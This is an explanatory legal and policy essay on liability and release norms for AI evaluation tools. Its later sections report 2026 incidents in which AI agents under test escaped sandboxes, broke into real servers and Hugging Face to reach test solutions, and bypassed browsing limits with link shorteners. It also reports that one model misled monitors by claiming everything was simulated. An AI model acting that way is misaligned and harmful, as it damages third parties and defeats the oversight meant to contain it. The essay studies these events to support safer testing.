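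Foreseeable misuse isn't enough by itself to make a publisher blameworthy, because almost every security tool can foreseeably be misused. The developers of nmap, for example, have always known that intruders scan networks too. How a publisher acts on that knowledge matters more. Rapid7 foresaw misuse of the BlueKeep exploit, waited for the fix and made the default behavior harmless. It seems fair to blame Rapid7 less than someone who publishes a complete attack framework and reconsiders only after the attacks have begun.

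A publisher's responsibility should also depend on how much of the attack the tool performs. Garak gives a thief a prompt that works on a shop's chatbot, but the thief has to do the rest. Artex can take an operator from the first survey of a network to the theft of its data. Its publisher therefore bears more responsibility than NVIDIA would in the garak case, and has stronger reasons to take precautions before release. By Nissenbaum's reasoning, this does not reduce the attacker's blame.

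### Good scores as proof of safety

People can also misuse an evaluation tool by presenting a favourable result as proof that a product is safe. In the AVISE study, all three of Meta's Llama models passed all 25 tests with the fixed script, once the researchers had corrected the automated judge's mistakes, but passed only eight or nine with the adapted script. A company selling a product built on one of these models could truthfully advertise the perfect score from the fixed script.

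The perfect score would mean very little. Lempinen and colleagues explain that the fixed script did badly mainly because the conversations drifted off course, so the models were passing a test that no longer measured what it was meant to. Even when the test is sound, luck can strongly affect a result from only 25 attempts. One model failed two of the 25 adapted tests, or 8%, and the researchers calculated that its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 25%.

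AVISE's publishers try to prevent overconfidence. They write that AVISE can't assess a system's security as a whole, and its automatic reports recommend at least 100 runs and a human review of important findings. If an operator's marketing department leaves those notes out, the operator is at fault, and the publishers have done about as much as anyone could ask.

A Texas case is an example of this, although it involved a company's own figures and no openly released tool. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells hospitals software for summarising patients' records, had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (the rate of serious invented statements) of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. In a settlement announced in September 2024,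 Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculates any such figure it advertises.

Open release makes a company's claims easier to check. A hospital could not easily have checked Pieces' figure, because the company had devised the measure and applied it itself. But a customer who sees a perfect AVISE score for a Llama model can download the tool, switch to the adapted script and rerun the tests.

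## What the law assigns to publisher, operator and model provider

When an AI test damages a stranger's computer, the laws most likely to apply were written for other problems, such as faulty products, careless conduct and hacking. An invented case helps show how they divide responsibility.

A volunteer publishes a free tool, under the MIT licence, that runs AI agents through hacking exercises. The tool leaves the network open unless the operator closes it, a default mentioned on one page of the documentation. A small firm builds the tool into its own testing software and sells tests to AI model providers. One provider orders a test of its newest model with the safety filters off. An employee of the firm forgets to close the network, and the agent attacks a real online shop with the same name as the fictional target. The shop, a limited company, prints customers' photographs. It loses its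 product pages, many of the stored photographs and €30,000 in sales, and spends €10,000 on repairs.

In the EU, California and England, the shop's best claim is against the firm. The volunteer has a good deal of protection, and the model provider's position is the least certain.

### Free software in EU law

Three EU laws could affect the volunteer, and all three treat free software leniently.

The AI Act requires a company that sells a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to make written agreements with its suppliers about the information and technical help it needs to comply. These suppliers can include firms that test and evaluate models, as Hartnett (2024) points out in *State of Open*. The duty does not extend to people who offer tools other than general-purpose AI models to the public under a free and open-source licence, according to the current text in the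 European Commission's *Article 25*. The EU amended the paragraph in July 2026 but kept this exemption. The European Commission's *Recital 89*, part of the Act's preamble, merely encourages developers of free tools to document them.

The volunteer therefore doesn't need an agreement with anyone, but the firm may need one if it tests high-risk systems. The firm has time to prepare. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the July amendments postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. The AI Act's article on these agreements would not help the shop, because it covers cooperation between suppliers and customers, not compensation.

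The European Union's Product Liability Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), does deal with compensation. It makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products even if they were not careless, and it expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. The EU corrected this date in May 2026 from December 9, which would have left a product released that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones.

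Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. The legislators did not want to hamper innovation or research, according to the recital reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. The exemption clearly covers volunteers, but it is less clear whether it covers companies that give tools away, because under the directive a company can supply a product commercially without charging for it. OpenAI offers Promptfoo free while building the technology into a product it sells, so a court might well consider its supply of Promptfoo commercial.

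A publisher could also argue that code on GitHub isn't a product. Another recital, which Lexaris reproduces, classes "mere source code" as information, but software as a product however its maker supplies it. Most evaluation tools are source code that people install and run, so they could be classed as either.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets security requirements for software and connected devices, most of which apply from December 11, 2027. It creates the role of "open-source software steward" for organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and keep it viable. A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy and cooperate with regulators. If it helps to develop the software, it must also report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Manufacturers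 have had to report such flaws since September 11, 2026, but stewards appear to have until December 2027, when the article that extends the duty to them takes effect. Regulators cannot fine a steward for any breach of the Act.

Only an organisation can be a steward, so the volunteer isn't one. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises guidance that the European Commission adopted in July. Under that guidance, an individual who offers free software is outside the Act, while a company with free and paid versions of the same software has a steward's duties for the free version. OpenAI may therefore be a steward of Promptfoo, and Meridian Labs could be a steward of the tools it maintains if businesses build on them. The guidance isn't binding, so a court could disagree.

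The steward's policy is the closest these laws come to a duty to look after a published evaluation tool. However, it has to address vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. A network that is open by default, as documented, may be unwise without being a vulnerability in that sense.

### Whether "as is" works against a stranger

The directive leaves national negligence law in place, so the shop can still sue the volunteer under it. California's broad rule, as summarised by the California Legislature (2025), is that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill. In both California and England, the shop would have to show that the volunteer owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and so caused the damage.

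The MIT licence's disclaimer of liability is a weak defence against such a claim, because a licence sets terms for people who use the software, and the shop never used it or agreed to those terms. The disclaimer is much more useful against the firm. If the firm pays the shop and then tries to recover the money from the volunteer, the volunteer can reply that the firm took the tool as is.

Even between the publisher and a user, a disclaimer has limits. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets a court reject an unreasonable exclusion of liability for negligence. This part of the Act covers only liability that arises in business, so a volunteer's disclaimer is safer there than a company's. Where the Product Liability Directive applies, a contract cannot remove an injured person's right to compensation.

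The volunteer is protected mainly because the shop's claim is weak. The documentation disclosed the open network, a professional firm decided to use the tool anyway, and the firm's employee then made a mistake. A court might doubt that the volunteer owed the shop any duty. The claim would be stronger if the documentation had promised a closed network, or if the volunteer had known about several similar accidents and done nothing. American publishers have some extra protection under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The Act lets some victims sue, but it rules out suits under it for negligently designed software.

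### Supplying a tool for crime

Publishers of attack tools such as Artex also have to consider criminal law. Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, added in 2006, makes it an offence to make or supply an "article", including a program, intending it to be used for hacking, or to supply one believing it is likely to be used that way. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

Belief is a much lower bar than intention. Many publishers of security tools know that criminals will use some of the copies, and could seem to be at risk. The Crown Prosecution Service, which handles most prosecutions in England and Wales, tells its lawyers that a legitimate industry produces dual-use articles. To judge how likely criminal use was, prosecutors are to ask:

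- whether the developer made the article solely to commit an offence
- whether it is widely available through legitimate commercial channels
- whether many people have it and use it legitimately
- how the criminal use compares with the article's original purpose

The volunteer and the publishers of Inspect and garak should all pass these tests easily. The question about commercial channels suits a product like Cobalt Strike better than a free download, but it is only one factor.

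Artex is a harder case, partly because it is unclear what has to be "likely". If 1,000 people download a tool and 20 of them are criminals, criminal use of the tool is almost certain, but criminal use of any particular copy is unlikely. A publisher would argue that the law applies to each supply separately. A prosecutor could argue that putting a tool on a public website is a single act of supply to everyone. The prosecutor's case would be easier to prove against someone who offered a copy of Artex after the FBI's alert than against its developer for offering it in the summer, assuming an English court had jurisdiction over either.

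EU law is more forgiving than section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act. A 2013 directive requires member states to punish people who distribute programs designed mainly for attacks on computer systems, but only if they intend others to use the programs for such attacks. The US hacking law has no close equivalent to section 3A, so a federal prosecutor would probably have to prove that the publisher conspired with the attacker or helped on purpose. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by running services that were open to everyone, including terrorists. The publisher of a free testing tool could make a similar argument.

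### The firm that ran the test

The firm is much easier to sue than the volunteer. It chose the tool, its employee forgot the setting, and it could have monitored the run. Employers are generally liable for mistakes their staff make at work. The shop could also sue the employee, but would gain little by it.

Robinson lists isolated networks, limited privileges and continuous monitoring among the controls that match the failures of 2026, but describes them as recognised practice rather than a settled legal standard for AI evaluations. A court would therefore have to decide what precautions a reasonable tester would have taken. By December 2026 the firm would struggle to argue that leaving the network open was reasonable, because Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute had all publicly described what could happen.

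The amount of compensation is less certain. English courts usually refuse damages in negligence for purely financial loss. In *Spartan Steel v Martin*, a 1970s case, contractors cut a factory's power cable. The factory recovered the value of the metal ruined by the power cut and the profit it would have made on that metal, but not the profit on metal it could not melt during the outage. California's Supreme Court ruled similarly in 2019, refusing compensation for lost income to businesses near a huge gas leak that had not damaged their property. French law allows compensation for financial loss more readily.

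In England and California, the shop must persuade the court that deleting its product pages damaged its property. If it succeeds, it can claim the €10,000 for repairs and probably at least some of the €30,000 in lost sales. If the court treats the harm as only financial loss, the shop may get nothing, even though everyone agrees that the firm was careless. The law on whether data counts as property for this purpose is not settled.

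California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, rules out one way the firm might blame the agent. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. The wording is broad enough to cover accidents during tests, although these do not seem to have been the main concern. The examples in the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) are of AI that coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

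AB 316 removes a defence without making anyone automatically liable. The firm may still argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, that something else caused the damage or that another party was more at fault. It could point out, for example, that the model provider asked for the filters to be off. AB 316 may not apply to the volunteer, since a tool that contains no model of its own might not count as AI.

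Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, holds that liability falls on whoever deployed the agent. Rutherford (2026), in *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice*, reports his view that agents "almost certainly will" go rogue when safeguards are insufficient. The more predictable such behaviour is, the harder it is for an operator to call an accident unforeseeable. Kolochenko's company sells security testing, though, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. It is also unclear who "deployed" an agent when one company starts it and another supplies it without filters.

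### Why product liability leaves the shop out

The shop might prefer to claim that the firm's software was defective, because it would not then have to prove carelessness. The European Union's directive would support parts of this claim. It treats a business that develops software and puts it to commercial use as a manufacturer, even if the business never sells a copy, and makes it liable for defective components that it chose to build in. The firm would therefore be liable for a defect in the volunteer's tool, although the volunteer is exempt. A court would consider the software's design, its instructions and how people could be expected to use it, and might find the software defective because a network was left open by default.

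The claim would still fail, because only natural persons can claim under the directive and the shop is a company. It would fail even if the owner ran the shop as an individual, because the directive excludes property that people use exclusively for professional purposes and any data they use professionally. The directive could cover a computer that the owner used for both work and family life, but not the business files on it.

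The shop's customers are in a better position because they are individuals and their family photographs aren't professional data. If the agent destroyed the only copies, the customers could claim their material losses from the firm. National law would determine whether they could also claim for distress, which is probably the larger part of the harm.

The directive would also help the customers prove their case. Once they had shown that their claim was plausible, a court could order the firm to disclose relevant material, presumably including its logs. If the firm refused, the court would presume that the software was defective. The customers would have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable, which is useful when operators are as hard to trace as some of those in 2026. The directive would give none of this help to the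 shop, which lost far more money than any customer did and would have to rely on national rules. The European Commission once proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 would not help the shop either, because it also excludes business property. California's product liability law is not restricted to consumers, but courts there have traditionally applied it to goods, and a test that the firm runs on its own computers looks more like a service.

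The firm would have more duties if it sold copies of its software to customers. According to Orrick, the Cyber Resilience Act covers software that customers install but usually not software that runs remotely. From December 2027, the firm would have to supply its product with a secure default configuration and minimise any harm the product does to services on other networks. Both requirements closely fit the shop's accident. The firm couldn't pass these duties on to the volunteer, and it would have to check the free components it used. If it broke a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, a court hearing the customers' claim would presume that the product was defective.

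### The model provider

The model provider trained the agent and asked for the filters to be turned off. The shop could argue that a careful company would first have insisted on proof that the network was sealed. The provider would reply that it had hired specialists to run the test safely and that their employee made the mistake. Both arguments are reasonable, and a court might divide the blame. In California, AB 316 prevents the provider, as the developer of the AI, from arguing that its model acted autonomously.

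The customers who lost photographs could also try a product liability claim against the provider. The EU's Product Liability Directive treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers and software as a product, even when customers use it over the internet. But a manufacturer is not liable for a product it never placed on the market or put into commercial use. The provider would argue that it had done neither, because the model was still being tested. If courts accepted this, the directive would offer little protection against accidents involving unreleased models.

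The provider of a released model would need a different defence. The directive protects a component's manufacturer if the defect in the final product results from that product's design or from instructions given by the final product's manufacturer. An evaluator who asks a provider to turn off the filters is arguably giving such an instruction. This defence would not help the provider in the invented case, because that provider itself asked for the filters to be turned off.

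The AI Act separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test those models, keep them secure and report serious incidents to the European Commission. A few thousand lost photographs and €40,000 in business losses probably wouldn't count as a serious incident.

### Hacking charges require intent

If a person had deliberately done to the shop what the agent did, it would be a crime. Yet nobody in the invented case is likely to face a hacking charge. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act contains three offences of damaging a computer, which govinfo (2014), the US government's publishing service, sets out in full:

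| What the person did | State of mind about the damage |
|---|---|
| Knowingly sent a program, code or command | Intended it |
| Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | Reckless |
| Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | None required, but there must be both damage and loss |

The employee intended the agent to attack a simulated computer. They did not intend to access or damage the shop's website, so none of the three offences fits. The agent may have worked out that the shop was real, as Anthropic's models sometimes did with their targets, but a prosecutor can't charge a model, and a court probably wouldn't treat the model's reasoning as the employee's intention.

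English law leads to the same result. Under the Computer Misuse Act, a person commits the basic hacking offence only if they intend to gain access and know that the access is unauthorised. The offence of impairing a computer covers recklessness about the damage, but the person must still know that they are acting without authority.

An employee who restarted the run after seeing in the logs that the agent had broken into a real shop would be in a far worse legal position, because they would know what the agent was doing and that nobody had authorised it.

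### Who could face a claim or a charge

| Party | European Union | California | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | Exempt from product liability; weak negligence claim | Weak negligence claim; no federal suit for negligent design | Weak negligence claim; section 3A only if they intended criminal use or believed it likely |
| Firm | Shop can sue for negligence; customers can also claim for a defective product | Shop can sue for negligence; firm can't argue that the AI acted autonomously | Shop can sue for negligence; financial loss is hard to recover |
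| Employee | Shop can sue, with little to gain; no hacking charge without intent | Same | Same, but the offences turn on intent and knowledge |
| Model provider | Arguable negligence claim; product claim doubtful before release | Arguable negligence claim; can't argue that the AI acted autonomously | Arguable negligence claim |

If the employee had opened the network in order to attack the shop, the first column and the last two would change. The employee would have committed a crime in all three places, and the firm might escape liability by showing that the attack had nothing to do with the employee's job.

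### How contracts move the cost

Contracts between evaluators and model providers can't reduce what either owes the shop, but they can determine who ends up paying. The usual method is an indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses if an outsider makes a claim. Contracts often cap it, for example at the price of the work.

When two parties cause the same damage, courts can often hold each liable for all of it. If a court does this with the firm and the model provider, the shop will probably collect its €40,000 loss from the provider, which has more money. How the firm and the provider then split the loss depends on their contract.

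| Contract between firm and provider | Firm finally pays | Provider finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| Firm indemnifies provider, without a cap | €40,000 | €0 |
| Firm indemnifies provider, up to its fee of €15,000 | €15,000 | €25,000 |
| Provider indemnifies firm, without a cap | €0 | €40,000 |

The shop receives €40,000 in every row. The contract would matter to the shop if the firm alone were liable and had only €5,000 in the bank, because an indemnity from the provider might then be the only source of the other €35,000.

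Indemnities also affect how careful each party is. By Calabresi's reasoning, the firm should bear the cost of an open network, because it could have closed the network most cheaply. If the provider covers all losses, the firm has less reason to check its settings, unless the provider inspects them. But an uncapped indemnity from a small firm may be worth very little, and the fear of a ruinous claim could drive small evaluators out of the business.

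Bargaining power probably matters as much as logic in how contracts assign responsibility. According to Robinson, Irregular's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and it raised $80 million in 2025, so it is better able than most evaluators to negotiate or to pay a claim. Its contracts with these companies aren't public, but they might settle whose job it was to check that the prompt matched the network. Robinson advises companies that buy AI agents to ask how the contracts behind an evaluation allocate responsibility, liability and indemnities.

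Under EU law, a manufacturer that compensates a victim can normally try to recover the money from whoever made the defective component. A small software company can have the manufacturer waive this right in their contract, which would help a start-up that sells sandbox software to a large evaluator. The volunteer doesn't need this protection and has no contract with the manufacturer that could include it.

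A student who runs a free tool can't negotiate the terms that come with it. The tool's licence disclaims liability, and the model usually comes with the provider's standard terms. If the agent damages a shop, the student may be the only party the shop can realistically sue, and also the party least able to pay.

### Claims from the 2026 incidents

Robinson's August 2026 survey of the test incidents mentions no lawsuit or prosecution. Someone may have started one since, and claimants often take much longer than a few months to go to court. Hugging Face did report the July breach to the police.

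Many of the known victims, such as the US Education Department and Epoch AI, would have little to claim, because a negligence claim requires damage. Hugging Face probably has one of the clearer losses, because it had to investigate and contain a break-in. As a company, it could not have used the EU's product liability rules even if they had applied in July.

In the United States, a victim who doesn't know the operator's name can often sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a model provider or cloud company to identify the account holder. This may cost more than repairing a small website, so it is mainly an option for victims with large losses.

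The operator's logs would be central to any such case. Robinson explains that US federal courts can act against a party that loses irreplaceable electronic records it should have preserved for a lawsuit, if it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them. The most serious penalties require proof that the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. An operator that learns its agent has broken into a stranger's server should therefore keep the logs, even if they are the best evidence against it.

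## Norms proposed for releasing and running safety tools

The law mostly determines who pays after a test has done damage. Since July 2026, several of the organisations whose tests went wrong have written rules to prevent a repeat. They build or test unreleased models, and their rules bind only themselves or their business partners. Older proposals cover releasing AI models and reporting flaws in them. Few people have written norms for publishers of free evaluation tools, so most of these rules need some adapting to apply to those publishers.

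The British and American governments have so far offered only advice on this subject. AISI writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers, though the practices it helps to establish could later inform formal standards. The ten practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026) are also voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that give highly capable agents long tasks with little human supervision. A student who leaves a strong model working on a hacking exercise over a weekend fits most of that description but is unlikely to read the document.

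### Before release

In April 2024 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, held a workshop with GitHub on the release of downloadable models. The Partnership's resulting paper, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, lists 15 measures and assigns each to one or more of four parties: the company that releases a model, the people who adapt it, the services that host it and the developers who build applications on it. The list covers models rather than tools, but several of the measures also apply to tools.

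One proposed norm is to review a tool for potential misuse before releasing it. The Partnership on AI wants model providers to test their models for misuse and let outsiders test them too. It also reports a suggestion that open models should meet a stricter standard than closed ones, because the provider can do less about them after release. A tool's publisher is similarly limited because it can't suspend anyone's copy. A reviewer could ask how much of an attack the tool performs, whether a fix is available for its targets, and whether the publisher could leave out the most dangerous part. Such a review might have caught the risk in Artex, an attack framework whose developer withdrew it only after criminals had adopted it, but would have done nothing about Irregular's open network. The publisher bears the burden of the review, which is mostly time, and a volunteer may struggle to find a qualified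 reviewer.

Staged release means starting with a few trusted users and widening access as evidence of safety builds up. The Partnership on AI recommends it for models that can act directly on the world. A tool's publisher could do the same with a private repository and a list of invited testers, and would know whom to warn about problems while access stayed limited. If the tool left its network open by default, ten invited testers might notice before 500 strangers relied on it. But outsiders have to wait, and someone has to decide who gets access. Copies can also leak, as happened with Cobalt Strike even though its owner vetted buyers.

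A statement of intended use takes much less work. The Partnership on AI asks model providers to document what a model is for, where it falls short and how to reduce the risk of misuse. It also suggests licences that prohibit harmful uses, but concedes that these are hard to enforce and conflict with open-source norms, under which a licence doesn't restrict what people do with the software. Inspect and garak could not add such a clause and remain open source in the usual sense. A statement in the documentation would help an operator who is about to run a tool on something it wasn't meant to test, though it wouldn't deter an attacker.

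Benchmark authors can also withhold the answers. This keeps the answers out of models' training data and stops agents from copying them from the internet. But the authors then have to run a scoring service or trust someone else to run it, and outsiders can no longer check the scoring themselves.

It is doubtful that withholding answers would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI wrote that its models broke in to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face's production systems, whereas the outside investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. On either account, the agents were after information they believed was being withheld, and a hidden answer key gives an agent another reason to break in. After the breach, Hugging Face instead pointed agents to a public copy of a benchmark. A neater solution for capture-the-flag tests is for the tool to generate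 a new flag for each run, so that there is no lasting answer key to steal.

### At release

Anthropic drew up the most detailed operating rules in August 2026, for outside evaluators. Under these rules, every hacking test runs by default in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox's only outside connection is to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox. The evaluator verifies this setup before each evaluation.

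Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these rules, and says it follows them too. The rules do not apply to customers who use its models with the normal safeguards, so someone running Inspect on Claude Fable 5 has not committed to them.

A maintainer could write much of this into the tool. The network would be closed by default, and the operator would have to open it deliberately. At the start of each run, the tool could also try to reach a known outside address from inside the container, and refuse to continue if it succeeded and the operator had not asked for internet access. This check would probably take a maintainer a day or two to write and add a few seconds to each run. It could miss some connections, because a sandbox that can't reach one address may still be able to reach another through a forgotten proxy,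 but it would probably have stopped the Irregular tests before they started. Specialists need the check as much as beginners do. When Anthropic searched its recent internal tests, it found that models had made use of various sandbox misconfigurations, though none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

The same check would not have stopped AISI's July tests, because the institute had opened the network on purpose. The missing safeguard was a clear scope. Anthropic requires every prompt to state the permitted targets and actions and the limits on network use. A tool can provide a field for each and not start until the operator fills them in. It could also repeat the scope every few turns, which seems worthwhile because Mythos 5 quickly returned to its attack in Anthropic's replays. The operator has to supply the scope, since no maintainer knows which computers an operator may attack.

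Anthropic and AISI both now want evaluators to confirm that a task has a permitted solution. That check would have caught AISI's faulty prompts. A published benchmark's author is best placed to do it, once, for all future operators. But the rule would exclude some of the most informative tasks. Some ExploitGym tasks have no known working exploit, and they are set partly to find out whether an agent can build one. An author could mark such tasks so that operators know to run them with tighter containment.

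Providing a security contact and naming a maintainer take relatively little effort. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Jonathan Spring of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, presented seven goals at a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation, including a published policy for reporting vulnerabilities. An evaluation tool's security contact should also be open to people who have never used the tool, such as a website owner who finds its name in the server logs.

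The Partnership on AI asks model providers for a policy on when they will stop supporting a model. The equivalent for a tool would be a notice on its front page listing who maintains it, which versions they still fix, and until when. No known incident in 2026 resulted from the lack of such a notice, but a notice would have made clear who maintains the first two versions of Petri.

### During a run

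After the July disclosures, Anthropic built a classifier that monitors its internal tests for a model trying to break out of its environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside evaluators must also run a monitor and give it the scope of the exercise, so it can distinguish authorised attacks from unauthorised ones. This addresses Irregular's complaint that existing monitors flag nearly everything a model does in a hacking test.

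AISI also promised live monitoring in August. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, reports that the institute has introduced this monitoring, along with tighter internet controls and redesigned tests, with support from the NCSC. OpenAI has concentrated on stopping runs quickly. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* says a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In July, AISI's staff needed about an hour after the first alert to stop the activity. By then the most serious attack had been going on for more than a day, so earlier detection would have helped far more than a faster stop.

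Operators pay for monitoring, and a monitor that is itself a language model adds to the cost of every run because it has to read everything the agent does. Anthropic also accepts monitors that apply fixed rules, which cost almost nothing. A public tool could include one that ends the run as soon as the agent contacts an address outside the permitted list. NIST, NSA and CISA add that operators should test the monitors and protect them from interference. That seems wise, since some of the monitors Anthropic tried on its own incidents had accepted Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated.

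A list of permitted addresses is a compromise between an open network and a closed one. AISI is building such fine-grained controls into its simulated networks and says it already had them in all its other evaluations. It also now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. A simple list might not have prevented the July attack. The agents needed the internet to download tools, and programmers publish many such tools on GitHub, where the agent made its fake accounts. A useful list would have to allow downloads from GitHub but block anything that posts to it.

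OpenAI's experience shows the risk of relying on such lists alone. Its environment for the ExploitGym runs had one way out, an internal server through which agents could install software packages, and the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in that server's software. Every permitted route depends on software that may have a flaw. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to look for flaws first, by having the model under test examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. This test should run without internet access, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. That is a lot to ask of a small operator, but a maintainer could do it once for the tool's default set-up and publish the result.

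In October Anthropic went further and ended live web access in its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). The cases that prompted this were milder than the July break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to bypass its browsing tool's limits. In one category of cases, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal.

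The decision matters because it covers ordinary tests as well as hacking exercises. It would have prevented an incident like the 200,000 requests to the US Education Department if the operator of that run had adopted it. It applies only to Anthropic's internal evaluations. OpenAI has made a similar change and now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Irregular still defends controlled access for some tests.

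The evaluator and the model provider can also review high-risk tests jointly and agree on the set-up beforehand. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it identifies such tests and handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. Its review would also cover credentials, when to stop a run and who must tell whom about an incident. Irregular plans a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers. A joint review or such documentation would probably have exposed the mismatch between Anthropic's prompt and Irregular's open network. A joint review takes staff time on both sides and uses up part of the two or three days that Irregular usually has for a round of tests.

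A volunteer or a student has nobody to hold a joint review with. The nearest substitute is a summary that the tool prints before a run and the operator has to confirm. It would list the network settings, the targets, the credentials inside the sandbox, and the limits on time and turns. Operators could easily click past it, as they usually can with such screens, but it would at least show them settings that somebody else had chosen.

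Irregular also intends to recheck its fictional company names before each run. Software can do this automatically by looking up every name in the scenario. A simpler solution is to give fictional companies addresses with endings such as ".test" or ".example". Internet standards have reserved a few such endings for decades, and nobody can register them, so the addresses will never belong to real companies. However, a model will probably identify the scenario as a test from the ending.

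### After an incident

The last three of the American agencies' ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The agencies define an incident as agents taking significant actions that nobody instructed. The definition therefore doesn't cover an attack in which someone deliberately directs an agent against a bank.

AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic have each done some version of this. Before publishing its report, AISI told GitHub what had happened, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and inform the users it had contacted. AISI notified OpenAI on August 3, six days after the first alert and one day before publication. Anthropic notified every US government agency whose website was involved in its October cases and briefed the White House. It withheld the organisations' names from the public, partly at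 their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face breach jointly with the company and told the maker of the breached software about the previously unknown flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited. It also gave Hugging Face special access to its models to help the company improve its defences, a sort of compensation in kind.

Notification would have spared the Education Department its 100-day wait, but the operator would first have had to notice the traffic in its logs. Even then, an operator may hesitate to report it, because a frank message to a stranger whose server is down could later be used as evidence in court. Irregular suggests that organisations agree in advance on how to share transcripts and other evidence, which would help regular partners more than strangers.

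Outside investigation has had one clear success. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that just preparing transcripts for METR led the company to discover its fourth break-in. AISI also planned a METR review. These reviews take weeks of skilled work and need access to confidential records, so they will remain rare. Someone using a free tool can get part of the benefit by publishing the log, after removing passwords and anything that identifies the victim.

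### Flaw reports and safe harbours

A person who finds a fault also needs a way to warn everyone else it affects. In 2025 a group of security, AI and legal specialists proposed a system for this in the paper "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough". Two of the co-authors, Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, summarise its main elements: a standard form for reporting flaws, clear rules for the people who look for them, legal protection for those people, and a central hub that collects reports and shares them. The hub matters because a flaw in one company's model often exists in others. (HackerOne runs paid programmes for finding flaws, so it would gain business from such a system.)

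The proposal and its successor, *FLARE-AI* (2026), both concern general-purpose AI models. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that AI companies had reporting channels. Their own open-source form has six required fields and can send a report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once.

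These channels are poorly suited to reporting faults in evaluation tools. The four AI companies' forms accept reports only about their own systems. The other eight forms cover any system, but some accept only security vulnerabilities, and a network that is documented as open by default may not count as one. A form for tools would need fields for the tool's release number, the type of sandbox, the configuration file and its origin, and any other projects that reuse the code. Someone would also have to settle disputes, because a maintainer may regard the open network as a feature. At the 2024 workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face included such a process in a similar scheme for AI systems.

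*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) calls on AI companies to commit to two protections for researchers who test their systems. The companies' terms of service prohibited much of the research needed to find serious flaws, and some researchers had lost their accounts without warning. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from legal action if they followed the rules for disclosing what they found. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities or nonprofits approve researchers, or by giving suspended users a proper appeal.

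This proposal covers access to released models rather than the release of tools, but it would affect many people who use the tools. A Petri user who risks losing an account for sending harmful prompts may switch to a downloaded model, which no provider monitors. An operator whose agent has caused an accident may keep quiet about it to avoid losing an account.

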